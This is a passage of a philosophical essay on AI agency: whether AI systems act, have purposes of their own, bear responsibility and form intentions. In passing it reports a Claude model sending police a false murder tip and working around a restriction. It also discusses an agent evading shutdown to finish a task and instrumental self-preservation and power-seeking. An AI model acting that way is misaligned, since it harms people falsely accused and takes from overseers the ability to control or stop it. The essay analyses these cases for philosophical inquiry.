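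Butlin calls this sensitivity to *instrumental value*. In his view, something is an agent if and only if it has learned, through a process sensitive to instrumental value, to produce some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs. Reinforcement learning therefore gives a system goals, whereas supervised learning does not. DQN remains an agent after its training ends, because its training still explains its moves.

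Engineers could record DQN's moves and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy them. The two would play alike, but Butlin says that only DQN would be an agent, because the second network's training took no account of where the moves lead. Yet people would predict the copy's moves as they predict DQN's, by asking which moves raise the score. If the copying happened to produce the same parameters, Butlin would have to say that one of two identical machines is an agent and the other is not. He accepts that agency depends on history in this way. Developers often do similar copying when they train a smaller language model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

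### Three conditions, five dimensions, seven capacities

Other accounts do not depend on how the system came about. In *Q&A* (2026), an interview by Franklin and Rachman, the philosopher Christian List says that an agent must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to interact with the environment in pursuit of them. He developed his views on agency partly by thinking about groups. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a public square does not. List describes organisations such as companies and the Roman Catholic Church as the first artificial agents, so he does not think an agent has to be an organism.

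These conditions are only as clear as our way of telling whether something has a goal. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will*, says we should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to regard the system as an agent. He uses a passage from Daniel Dennett to answer the objection that an AI system is only a mechanism. We consist of cells, each "a mindless mechanism", and nobody infers from this that we do not act. This answers the objection well, but it gives no positive reason to think that any particular machine acts.

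Instead of conditions that a system either meets or fails, Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions on which it can score higher or lower:

- *Goal-directedness*: there are states that the system seeks in many kinds of situation and maintains when something disturbs them.
- *Autonomy*: it starts its own behaviour, and relies on what it has learned more than on what its designers built in.
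- *Efficacy*: it affects the world without anyone else having to step in.
- *Planning*: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, using a learned sensitivity to instrumental value.
- *Intentionality*: it acts for reasons.

"Intentionality" here means the capacity for intentional action, not the property of being about something. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that a system that uses a model of its environment to search ahead can act for reasons. Dung thinks this shows only that the system chooses actions by their expected results, and that the reasons must also be reasons *for the system*. He suggests that a system would meet this condition if it had beliefs and could reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, but he leaves open whether less would be enough.

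*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025, working paper updated July 2026) lists seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Expectation means estimating how much value each available behaviour is likely to bring, and learning means revising those estimates when the outcome differs. Chai and Railton's simplest examples of agents are a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner. The larva has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and starts and stops according to the dust. A speck of dust in a draught might follow the same path across the floor, but nothing about the speck is organised around getting anywhere. A motion-activated light switch has only a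 fixed set of responses, and Chai and Railton credit it with very little agency.

### Goals that undo one another

Shea, in *Representation and Agency* (2026), argues that an agent needs some coherence among its goals. Without it, a system could be good at pursuing each goal and still achieve nothing. Shea likes food and he likes his friends' good opinion, so he does not gorge himself at a buffet. If he put food first at one moment and his friends' opinion first at the next, each choice would undermine the other, however well he worked out how to achieve each goal.

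Shea thinks that philosophers have overlooked this requirement because some accounts include it without mentioning it. If having a goal just means behaving in a certain pattern, a system that keeps undoing its own work lacks the goal because it lacks the pattern. But if having a goal means having a certain internal representation, a system could have many such representations that conflict, so the account has to add that the system has some way of trading its goals off fairly consistently. More sophisticated systems need this more because they have more ways to undermine their own efforts. The requirement is also a matter of degree, since Shea says that a good deal of incoherence is normal in people.

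The requirement helps identify what the agent could be when a language model runs in a loop. The same model may be helping a tenant draft a complaint while it helps the landlord draft a reply. If the model as a whole were the agent, it would constantly be working against itself. A single run of the loop, together with any files it saves, usually has one task and is a much better candidate. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) objects that even a single run may be inconsistent, and that a record "riddled with contradictions" would undermine most attempts to identify an agent in it. That is a reason to examine the run, though a person's diary might be just as contradictory.

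### Four machines

Butlin and Dung discuss some of the machines below, and the other verdicts come from applying the definitions. The "present AI agent" is one whose language model was trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps.

| Account | Thermostat | Pocket calculator | Chess program | Present AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | No | No | Only if it has beliefs and pro-attitudes | Only if it has beliefs and pro-attitudes |
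| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Butlin | No, because it has not learned | No | Yes if it learned by playing, no if programmers supplied its strategy | Yes |
| List | Doubtful | No | Yes, within the game | Yes |
| Dung | At most slightly goal-directed | Not goal-directed | Goal-directed, and able to plan if it learned to | High on planning and efficacy, mixed on autonomy, unclear on acting for reasons |
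| Chai and Railton | Very low profile | Almost no profile | Low or high, depending on how much it learns | Fairly high, though people usually set its final goals |

A calculator does more complicated work than a thermostat but has less claim to be an agent. Dung explains that a calculator has no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining. If you open a window and the room cools, a thermostat turns the heating back on, but a calculator that loses power halfway through a sum does nothing to finish it. List still considers the thermostat a doubtful case. Its sensor, set temperature and heater could pass for a representation, a goal and a means of pursuing it, but "it switches on below 20 degrees" explains all its behaviour, and adding that it wants the room to be warm explains nothing more.

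Accounts of agency disagree about whether it matters how a chess program acquired its skill. Deep Blue searched ahead using an evaluation of positions that its makers had largely worked out, while Google DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Butlin says that planning with a model supplied by a programmer is not enough for agency. Under List's conditions, both programs pursue victory by choosing moves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise calls a chess-playing AI goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, regardless of how it learned to play. This seems the better test for minimal agency. If Kasparov blocked one line of attack, Deep Blue would look for another, and that flexibility made it natural to say the program had a goal.

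The AI agent does not meet the criteria of Barandiaran and colleagues because it does not maintain itself as an organism does. Davidson's row is unsettled because people disagree about what it takes to have a belief. If a system has beliefs whenever ascribing them to it lets us predict it well, both a chess program and an AI agent may qualify.

On the less demanding accounts, then, Claude Haiku 4.5 can act. The incidents in which Claude worked around a restriction are better evidence of this than the false murder tip, because Dung defines a goal-directed system as one that keeps moving toward the same state when something gets in the way.

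### Do language models fall short?

Sceptics about language models often rely on claims about how the models work, some of which are out of date. In 2022 Butlin denied that models such as GPT-3 were agents. In pretraining, a model's prediction has no effect on which word comes next, so the model cannot learn to produce an output for the sake of what follows. Butlin said that to learn this, it would need training in which its outputs affected its later inputs, and some way of evaluating whole sequences of outputs. Reinforcement learning on long tasks provides both. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly says that a model trained only to match human text is not goal-directed, but that developers typically make it so afterwards.

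Butlin's argument therefore counted against GPT-3 being an agent and now counts in favour of its successors being agents. Some of their outputs may still not be actions, because Butlin holds that a system becomes an agent gradually, as the right kind of learning comes to explain more of its outputs. For example, reinforcement learning may explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 completed a form, while pretraining explains why it wrote a sentence beginning "I recall seeing someone" in it.

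Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model's operation is "fully characterized by probabilistic input-output mappings learned from data", and that random variation in its output is not choice. A program does usually pick each next word by a weighted random draw, and Keshet is right that a draw is not a choice, but defenders of machine agency don't need to claim otherwise. If engineers switch off the randomness, an AI agent will still open a web page in one situation and edit a file in another, depending on what the task needs. DQN also has an input-output mapping, and perhaps a sufficiently detailed description of a brain would give us one. Having such a mapping doesn't rule out action, just as Dennett's mindless cells don't. Keshet also requires a system to make commitments, own them and be able to answer for them, which is more than minimal agency requires.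 A machine might lack all this and still act in the way an animal does.

The most detailed case comes from Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*. They say that a language model is not the product of its own activity and is not even directly affected by it, that it does not generate its own goals, and that it is only partly the source of its interaction with its environment. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". These claims have fared differently since:

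- A model's activity normally leaves its parameters unchanged, but an AI agent that saves notes is affected by what it did yesterday, because it reads the notes today.
- ChatGPT used to wait for someone to type, and Dung too counted this against its autonomy. An AI agent can start when a timer goes off or an email arrives, and then continue for hours. Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up its own example tasks when it sent the tip. A person had still set it to work.
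- No present AI agent keeps itself in existence by its own activity, as a bacterium does. Those who think that agency requires this have no reason to change their minds.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, ask for less. They say that what an agent does must depend on what it has individually learned and done, on what it is able to do, and on its surroundings, and that its actions must change these in turn. An agent also forms new goals. A capuchin monkey that learns from its companions to crack food open with a stone may go on to try cracking open anything it finds. In their judgment, language models were not agents yet. They did think that one could make a case for the characters in Smallville, a simulated town in which each character was run by a language model that kept a record of its experiences and planned from it. They suggested combining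 such a memory with the tools of Coscientist, a system that looked up chemical reactions online and carried them out in a laboratory.

AI agents with saved memories and real tools are now common, so machines have much of what they lacked in 2024. They are weakest at forming new goals. Chai and Railton say that today's systems form sub-goals and plans but that people mostly set their end goals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also treat a model's tendency to make things up as a sign that it is not an agent, but this is a poor test, because people often misremember things and can still act.

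A recent survey, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), finds "no strong evidence" that AI systems have the forms of agency that people attribute to them in certain contexts. This conclusion is fair if the agency in question requires beliefs and reasons of one's own, but it is too strong for minimal agency, unless nothing could count as evidence of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) come close to this view in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, where they find technical and conceptual problems both in inferring goals from behaviour and in looking for them in a model's internal states.

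Wong also sees faults in both approaches, but more usefully proposes combining them. Tests of behaviour are too permissive. In 1944, for example, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people described moving geometric figures as if they were agents. Tests of internal organisation are too strict, because they tend to be based on humans or animals and exclude systems built differently. Used together, each test can reveal some of the other's mistakes. If a system behaved exactly like an agent but we discovered that nothing inside it could support such behaviour, we would stop calling it an agent.

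### Agency as a matter of degree

The main attraction of Dung's profiles is that they do not force us to rank everything on one scale. A cat acts without being told to and acquires new tastes but cannot plan a week's programming, while an AI agent may be able to plan the programming but usually has to be given the job. Which of them is more of an agent depends on which capacities we are comparing and how we weigh them. A profile also shows which capacity a new system has gained, which simply calling it an agent does not.

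van Lier (2023), in *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, also thinks that agency comes in degrees, and gives a helpful explanation of why accounts of it look so different. Philosophers may build up an agent in imagination by adding one capacity at a time, compare machines with agents we already know, try to mark agents off from everything else, or study what researchers mean by the word. Profiles suit the step-by-step building. A list of necessary and sufficient conditions suits the marking off. One of van Lier's reasons for calling laboratory AI systems "agents" is less convincing, namely that the word shows where researchers are trying to go. People who hope to build a bridge do not yet have one.

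Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that a system can have some agent-like qualities, but they insist on a threshold for agency because we treat agents differently. They say that we rely on machines but do not trust them, and that we should keep fail-safes in place if language models are merely agent-like. But we need fail-safes against agents too, such as locks on shops. Safety depends on what a system is likely to do, and we may learn more about that from a profile of its agent-like qualities than from a verdict on whether it is an agent. Treating agency as a matter of degree also leaves room for clear cases, just as baldness comes in degrees but some people are certainly bald.

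Treating agency as a matter of degree raises a problem, because it is not obvious that everything the scale measures is agency. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency because they score low on efficacy. It seems more accurate to say that they are as much agents as anyone else but can do very little. Similarly, when engineers connect a language model to a web browser, they increase its efficacy without changing any of its parameters. We could say that the model has become more of an agent, or that people have given it more tools to act with.

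A profile also rates the system rather than a particular event. Davidson's climber can plan, pursue goals and reflect on his reasons as well as ever when his hands open, but he does not let go of the man on purpose. However high Claude Haiku 4.5 scores, we would have to know how the request to submit the form came about in that run before we could say that sending the tip was something it did.

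## Can something designed and trained have purposes of its own?

Suppose that sending the false tip was something Claude Haiku 4.5 did. A critic could still say that it did not act on its own account, since Anthropic trained it and set it to work on example tasks. On this view, it resembles a sheepdog that pens sheep only because the farmer wants them penned. But the dog also wants its dinner and dislikes the cold, whoever bred and trained it. The critic doubts that a machine has any purposes beyond those of the people who train and use it.

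The objection can mean at least three things. It may mean that someone else chose the machine's goals. It may mean that the machine has nothing at stake. Or it may mean that the makers' influence excuses the machine from blame, as brainwashing might excuse a person. The case of a conscript shows that these claims are different. Other people choose his goals, but his life is at stake, and he can still be to blame for what he does under orders.

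### Goals that someone else specified

An app that monitors people's mental health might overestimate the risk that a user will harm himself when the signs are unclear. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, says that the software's workings alone cannot explain this caution. It makes sense only because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. Popa grants that such an app can have minimal agency. It may learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance, and it may set itself sub-goals. But in Popa's view those sub-goals serve a goal that belongs to the people who designed and approved the app.

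Popa argues that animals are different because we can attribute survival and reproduction to them as goals, even if they cannot represent these goals. The difference would remain even if scientists made artificial organisms that could reproduce. The offspring would exist because the research project called for them, perhaps because breeding took fewer resources than making each generation from scratch.

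This confuses the reason something exists with the purposes it has. Some parents conceive a child partly so that blood from the umbilical cord can treat a sick brother or sister. Their purpose helps explain why the child exists, but it doesn't make her later goals theirs. A sheepdog is closer to a machine, because people bred its ancestors to herd and trained it to answer a whistle. If the dog is keen to herd, that keenness is still its own. Popa could reply that the dog also has biological goals, but then having purposes of its own would depend on those goals, not on whether somebody specified the herding.

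Popa mainly wants to keep responsibility with the people who design and approve AI systems. We can do that without saying that the machine's goals are really theirs. A farmer has to answer for a dog that attacks a neighbour's sheep, though attacking the sheep was never the farmer's goal.

*Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) examines a related suspicion, that a robot's agency is only derived from its designer's because the design ties everything the robot does to what the designer intended. Its main target is the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker's 1981 argument that computers cannot act. Baker held that acting requires intentions, and that forming an intention means thinking and endorsing something like "I shall do this". In her view, only a being with a first-person perspective can think that, and a computer cannot acquire such a perspective by applying rules to the information it receives.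 Berkich objects that people rarely have such thoughts before they act. He gives the example of a caveman climbing a tree to escape a sabre-toothed tiger, who would probably not escape if he had to think this first. Baker later accepted that a dog digging up a bone reasons from its own point of view without having any concept of itself.

Berkich also thinks that Baker had too narrow an idea of programming. He describes a wind-up toy car steered by notched plastic disks. As a disk turned, its notches moved a lever that steered the wheels, so each disk sent the car along a fixed route. Baker treats every machine as a more complicated version of this car, and programming as cutting notches. But we can imagine a car that senses obstacles and cuts new notches to get round them, or one that adjusts its notches by trial and error as it gets nearer to its destination. Another might start with many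 disks, throw away those that leave it stuck and make varied copies of the rest. Strictly speaking, programs that evolve in this way have no programmer. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity were real machines that sensed obstacles, mapping the ground in front of them and working out their own routes.

These examples show that a designer need not supply a machine's information or know what it will do. In each of them, though, the final goal still comes from people. People chose the car's destination and decided that a disk is bad if it leaves the car stuck. Mission control told the rovers where to go, as Berkich himself says. Popa could accept all of this, since Popa already allows that machines set their own sub-goals.

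So the makers or users of a machine may well have specified its final goals. Whether they did is a factual question, but the further claim that a goal specified by someone else cannot also be the agent's own is conceptual, and the sheepdog is a counterexample to it.

### Goals that nobody wanted

In some cases nobody specified the goal. Suppose engineers train a program to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. The program may learn to run to the right instead, and run past the coin when the engineers move it. Having a goal of one's own seems to require more than having a goal that nobody else specified, since otherwise a mistake in training would be enough to give the program one.

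Shea agrees that unwanted goals are not enough to give an AI system purposes of its own. His paper "Agency, AI, and acting for a purpose of the agent's own" was published in *Mind & Language* in November 2026, and he summarises it in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026). He says that organisms and AI agents both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but that current AI agents act for purposes others have imposed on them, while organisms have their own. In nature, purposes arise "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", which does not happen in current AI systems, even when they pursue goals that conflict with what people wanted.

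On this view, a purpose is an agent's own because of how it originated, and it isn't enough that nobody imposed it. Bacteria show how this might work. Those that swam towards sugar survived and left descendants that do the same, so getting sugar became the purpose of the swimming because it kept the swimmers alive. Training also preserves behaviour that has succeeded, but the engineers decided what counted as success. The program kept running to the right because doing so earned points under a scoring system they had set up, and the points did nothing to keep the program going.

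It is still a little odd to call running to the right an *externally imposed* purpose, since nobody meant to impose it. We could distinguish a system's goal from the purpose of its behaviour. The program's goal is to reach the right-hand edge of the screen, but the purpose of its running is to collect coins, just as a badly cut key is still for the front door even if it only opens the shed. On this view, the program has a goal that is nobody's purpose, including its own.

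Shea does not think that only living things can have purposes of their own. He says that the source of such purposes is not "organocentric", that AI systems could come to have them in the same way, and that there are "tiny hints of that already". If the bacteria are a good guide, we might look for machines whose behaviour persists because it keeps them going. A population of AI agents that earned the money for their own computing, and copied themselves whenever they could afford to, would be a candidate even if people had built the first ones to do bookkeeping. Shea thinks we have a choice, and could instead make AI systems increasingly powerful tools while organisms remain the only source of purposes.

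His position is therefore partly conceptual and partly empirical. What makes a purpose an agent's own is a conceptual question, but the "yet" in his title is an empirical claim about how people have built and trained AI systems so far. Ziff thought the word "robot" settled the matter, so his argument did not allow for future robots to be different.

### Having something at stake

The philosopher Tom Cochrane ties goals more closely to staying alive in *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026). He says a footballer's sub-goal of running past a defender means nothing without the larger goal of scoring, which in turn means nothing outside the game. Likewise, the sub-goals an AI agent comes up with mean nothing apart from the aims of the people who programmed and instructed it. In his view, a genuine agent has goals in order to promote what it cares about. He thinks AI agents are unlikely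 to care about anything independently, because caring grows out of the processes by which living things constantly rebuild their bodies and keep themselves alive.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, likewise argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, and he concludes that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't be. Hossaini, in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, draws a similar contrast between organisms and current AI systems, but he thinks agency of the biological kind could emerge in digital systems, even ones that aren't very intelligent. He considers this a more plausible danger than a runaway superintelligence.

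Almost any goal gives a system some reason to stay switched on, so a machine that resists being switched off need not have a stake in its own survival. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, counts self-preservation, acquiring resources and seeking power among the *instrumental goals* that concern AI safety researchers, which are goals a system pursues as a means to something else. An AI agent that evades a shutdown to finish formatting a spreadsheet has no further use for survival once the spreadsheet is done. A bacterium's survival, by contrast, does not serve a separate task of this kind. Fourie treats advanced AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from outside, through their design.

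Sustaining itself is not enough to give something a stake either. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it and draws in the air it needs, but nothing matters to the flame. People also care about many things that do not help them to live. A hunger striker may care more about a political cause than about her life. Cochrane can reply that the striker's capacity to care developed out of staying alive, even though she now uses it against her own survival. This is probably true of human beings, but it explains how animals came to care and doesn't show that this is the only way to come to care.

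The conceptual part of this objection is plausible. It would be strange to say that something had a purpose of its own if failure could not set it back in any sense. What counts as a setback is less clear. If it means damage to the processes that keep the system in existence, present AI agents have little at stake, because people supply the electricity and repair the hardware, but engineers could change that. If it means that failure has to feel bad, we would need to know whether the machine feels anything, and we might not be able to learn that even from a complete record of its training.

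### Plum, Ernie and the argument from manipulation

The objection about blame is separate, because a person can have purposes, care deeply about them and still have an excuse. In an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because she values the work above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as gifted but has other interests. Their dean wants more work from Beth and has brainwashers secretly replace her values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and wholeheartedly approves of doing so. Mele says that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not because of how they acquired their values, even though their minds are now alike in every relevant way.

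Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to machines in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. They note that when philosophers name a capacity that robots lack, roboticists promise to build it. So Hakli and Mäkelä grant for the sake of argument that robots could have all such capacities, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their values. They argue that even then, being the product of engineering could undermine a robot's autonomy and therefore its responsibility. They repeat the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

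Beth is an imperfect model for a new machine, however. The brainwashers destroyed values she already had, and a machine that has just come into existence had none to destroy. Whether a language model is like Beth depends on what was there before each stage of its training. If pretraining alone produced a system with values, then reinforcement learning did to it roughly what the dean did to Beth. If pretraining produced only an ability to continue any kind of text, there was nobody to brainwash. Retraining a finished AI agent would be a better match. (Putnam's remark that a reformed criminal is still a person after his brain operation doesn't tell us whether to blame him for what the operation led him to do.)

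Mele has another example for beings designed from the start. The goddess Diana lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Knowing all the facts and laws, she assembles a fertilised egg in a woman that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Thirty years later Ernie thinks the matter over, decides to do it and does it. If Ernie is not responsible, and his origins do not differ in any way that matters from everyone else's in that universe, then nobody there is responsible for anything.

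The American philosopher Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion through four stories in which a Professor Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons:

1. Just before Plum starts to deliberate, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he would often reason selfishly, as he does now.
3. Plum's community trained him so strictly in childhood that he reasons the same way.
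4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe.

In every story, Plum approves of the desires he acts on and can take moral reasons into account. Pereboom thinks that Plum is not to blame when the neuroscientists press the button, and that no change from one story to the next makes a relevant difference. He concludes that the ordinary Plum is not to blame either.

Mele's zygote argument and Pereboom's four cases are both arguments against *compatibilism*, the view that people can be responsible even if determinism is true. Neither is specifically about machines, so anyone who uses such stories to excuse machines has to explain why the same reasoning would not also excuse everybody else.

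### Is design a kind of manipulation?

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, distinguishes two ways of controlling someone. If X secretly arranges things so that Y can only harm Z, but Y wants to harm Z anyway, Y is to blame. If X instead plants the wish to harm Z in Y's mind, Y does what he wants but is not to blame, because the wish is X's work. Courtenage argues that designers control machines in the second way, because the design supplies the beliefs and desires on which a machine bases its choices. Letting the machine rewrite its own program would not change this, since the original design would guide the rewriting. People design companies too, but Courtenage thinks companies can be responsible because their human members have wills that no founder designed.

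Courtenage also argues that a designed machine cannot, by definition, be free, because a design that did not control the machine would give its makers no assurance that it would achieve their goal. This fits a program that sorts photographs of faces, but it fits today's AI agents less well, because their developers try to get such assurance and often fail. Anthropic, for example, did not design Claude to send the police a false tip. Courtenage makes an exception for a sufficiently "weak" design. His example is a robot whose makers tell it only to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how. Such a robot might be free enough to be responsible, although he does not say where the threshold lies. Given this exception, having a designer is not enough to excuse a machine, and we have to find out how much control its makers had.

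Philosophers answer Pereboom in two main ways, with different consequences for machines. A *hard-line* reply accepts that Plum is responsible even when the neuroscientists press the button. On that reply, neither design nor manipulation would excuse a machine that met the other conditions for blame. A *soft-line* reply finds a relevant difference between the stories. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that pressing the button interferes so directly with what leads to the killing that Plum does not exercise his agency at all. Pereboom reports in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that Fischer also excuses Plum when the manipulation is immediate, but holds him responsible when the neuroscientists did all their work at the start of his life. If Fischer is right, training before release would not excuse an AI agent, but altering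 its internal states in the middle of a task might.

Another soft-line reply is that Plum has an excuse only because somebody *intended* him to turn out as he did. This would distinguish Ernie, whom Diana planned, from the rest of us. Fischer rejects this reply in *Zygote Argument Remixed*. He imagines that Ernie's parents, John and Mary, conceived him with a specific intention about what he would do thirty years later, and says that this does not affect whether he is responsible for doing it. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), he agrees with Mele that responsibility depends partly on a person's history but maintains that compatibilists can answer the zygote argument.

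The appeal to intention also has an awkward result for machines, because it would deny them an excuse in just the cases where their makers' control had failed. It would excuse a weapon for killing the people its designers meant it to kill, but not an AI agent for deceiving someone because of an accident in its training.

### Upbringing and evolution

Nobody chooses their genes, parents or first language. Evolution shaped us without any aim, and our parents and teachers shaped us with aims of their own. If we are still responsible for what we do, then a machine cannot be excused merely because it did not consent to how it was made or because its makers had aims for it. Any difference in responsibility between us and a machine must depend on how strictly its makers' influence determines what it does, and on what it can do about that influence afterwards.

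Hakli and Mäkelä describe a boy who takes over the values of his father, a tyrannical soldier, and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing he grows uneasy, goes through a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we can even imagine a robot changing like this, for example one that thinks it used to work in a factory but got bored and now does mathematics. But the robot they grant for the sake of argument can examine its values and adopt the ones best supported by reasons, as the soldier's son did. Courtenage would object that the robot must judge its values by standards its makers gave it. But the son also judged his father's values by standards he had picked up from somewhere, and we do not usually think this makes his new values any less his own.

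Present AI agents are in a worse position than the son because of how companies train and run them. An agent's parameters are normally fixed, so it can carry a change of heart forward only in notes, which a later run may not read. The company can also retrain its model, which the soldier could not do with his son.

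## What would a machine need in order to intend something?

A man who runs a deep bath knows that he is using up the hot water his flatmate wanted. He doesn't intend to use it up, even though he does so in pursuit of a goal. So even if a machine has goals, whoever they came from, we still have to work out which of its effects it intended. Anscombe, Davidson and the American philosopher Michael Bratman proposed different ways to tell, and a machine would need different things to meet each of them.

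### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe identifies intentional actions as those to which a certain question "Why?" applies. The question asks for a reason for acting, not a cause. Suppose a man knocks a glass off the table. If he says a face at the window made him jump, he gives a cause. If he says he wanted the waiter's attention, he gives a reason. He still accepts the question if he answers "no particular reason", but he rejects it if he says he didn't know he was doing it, or found out only when he heard the crash.

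The answers to "why are you doing that?" often form a series. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney describe a man moving a pencil across a page. He is moving it to draw a robot, and he is drawing the robot to express his enthusiasm for the way people and AI work together. He knows this without having to watch his hand. They take three criteria for intentional action from the philosopher John Schwenkler: the person knows that he is doing it, knows this without observing himself, and can explain why without observing himself.

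Anscombe illustrated this kind of knowledge with a man who goes round the shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper has butter on his list but margarine in his basket, the mistake is in his shopping, and he should change what is in the basket. If the detective has written "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record, which he should correct.

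An AI agent often has something like the list carried by Anscombe's shopper. The agent writes that it will make a program pass a test, and when the test fails, it changes the program rather than the plan. But if someone later asks why it changed the program, it can infer an answer from the transcript, as the detective could. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the agent has the kind of knowledge Anscombe meant.

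Anscombe's condition may also be too strict. Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once. He can't tell whether the tenth is coming out, but if it is, he is making ten copies intentionally. Anscombe's defenders can reply that he at least knows what he is trying to do. Anscombe did not require an agent to be able to answer the question aloud, since she thought a cat stalking a bird has an intention it cannot express. So a machine might not need to talk to have intentions, and always having an answer might not be enough to show that a chatbot has any.

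Zhang and Varshney demand more, arguing that people learn to give reasons in communities of conscious beings who share meanings, and that an AI system's explanations are only "simulations of reason-giving". This may be how people learn to explain themselves, but the cat can intend something without having learned to explain itself. Their argument also assumes that AI systems are not conscious, which they treat as obvious.

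### Beliefs, desires and plans

On Davidson's analysis, an agent acts intentionally when its beliefs and desires explain the action by causing it in the right way. The agent therefore needs beliefs and desires, but it doesn't need to know itself well.

O'Brien, in *Intentional agency*, uses the example of a bee to work out how much more an agent needs. She supposes that detecting nearby nectar directly triggers the bee's flight, so it keeps trying to reach the nectar however much evidence it has that an impassable barrier is in the way. To be an intentional agent, she suggests, the bee would have to update its information, have a desire that could become inactive when there was no way to satisfy it, and have some independence from the desires that biology or a designer had given it.

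She then imagines a computer with informational and desire-like states. In a certain informational state, it has an 80 per cent chance of suppressing a desire its designer gave it and a 20 per cent chance of acting on that desire. The designer hasn't determined what it will do, but it is still not clear that the computer *itself* is in control. Some philosophers say that every theory like Davidson's has this problem, because it describes one event causing another and leaves out the agent. Defenders answer that the events are the agent's own thoughts, which guide the behaviour as it unfolds. If the objection succeeds, it counts against people as much as machines, since a description of someone's neurons also leaves out the agent.

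O'Brien doesn't think intending requires a grasp of right and wrong. A cat gives up stalking a pigeon when a large dog comes near, without judging that the dog is a reason to retreat. A child reaching for her friend's apple decides to leave it because she thinks taking it would be wrong. O'Brien argues that both can be intentional agents, with the child in a more demanding sub-category.

Davidson's early account had little room for intentions that nobody has acted on yet. He later accepted that a man can intend to build a squirrel house and never start. Bratman made such cases central in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). A woman may *want* both to visit her sister on Friday and to finish a report at home. Once she *intends* to visit her sister, she stops weighing the two, works out which train to catch and turns down a Friday lunch that would make her miss it. She can change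 her mind, but she needs a reason to reopen the question. Bratman thinks beings with limited time and many things to coordinate need commitments like this.

His best-known example shows how the account separates what people intend from what they merely expect. One bomber pilot plans to kill schoolchildren to terrorise the enemy. Another plans to destroy a munitions factory and knows that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Suppose a troop movement would help the pilots' side but lead the enemy to evacuate the school. The pilot who intends to kill the children has to rule out the movement, because it would wreck his plan. The other pilot has no such reason, because the children's deaths play no part in how he plans, though he may be just as much to blame.

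To intend something in Bratman's sense, a machine would need a state that persists unless the machine has reason to reconsider, leads it to look for means, and rules out conflicting options. In 1988 Bratman and the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack outlined a program that would work this way. Its existing plans would filter out most new options before it spent time on them, but an override would let through those important enough to justify changing the plan.

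Nobody built such a filter into today's language models, but they do some planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After a line ending in "grab it", the model's internal activity represented "rabbit" as a possible last word before it had written any of the next line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The planned ending therefore shaped the words that came before it. But the plan lasted for only one line, and the experiment didn't test whether the model would keep to it when a more attractive option came up. An AI agent's written to-do list lasts longer, but it counts as a commitment only if the agent lets it constrain what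 it does.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that language models undertake any commitments. He uses the word in the philosopher Robert Brandom's sense, in which a commitment is a social standing. Other people can challenge and sanction someone who has one, and no test of a model's abilities could show that it has this standing. This is a reason to doubt that a model can promise or vouch for anything. It doesn't show that a model can't intend, because a castaway can commit himself to building a raft when nobody is there to hold him to it.

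### Are a machine's states about anything?

An intention to catch a train must be about a train. All three analyses therefore assume that an agent's states are about things, a property called intentionality. The American philosopher John Searle argued that running a program could never give a machine's states this property.

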